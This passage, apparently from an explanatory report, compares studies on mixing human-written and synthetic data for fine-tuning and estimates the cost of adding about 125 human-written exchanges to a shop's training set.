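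Banerjee and colleagues found that mixing human and synthetic data didn't beat using the better source alone. This doesn't contradict Ashok and May's earlier finding that 2.5% human data helped, because Banerjee and colleagues tested much larger human shares. They spent 95–99% of a $13,000 budget on human data, and human pairs made up 13–43% of the resulting helpfulness sets.

The shop can try adding a small share of human-written data almost for free, since it already has a few hundred real exchanges. It could add 125 of them to the training data and keep the rest for testing. Writing another 125 from scratch would cost about $130 if the writer worked at the Italian editor's speed, which is less than the cost of double-reading a random sample of 300.
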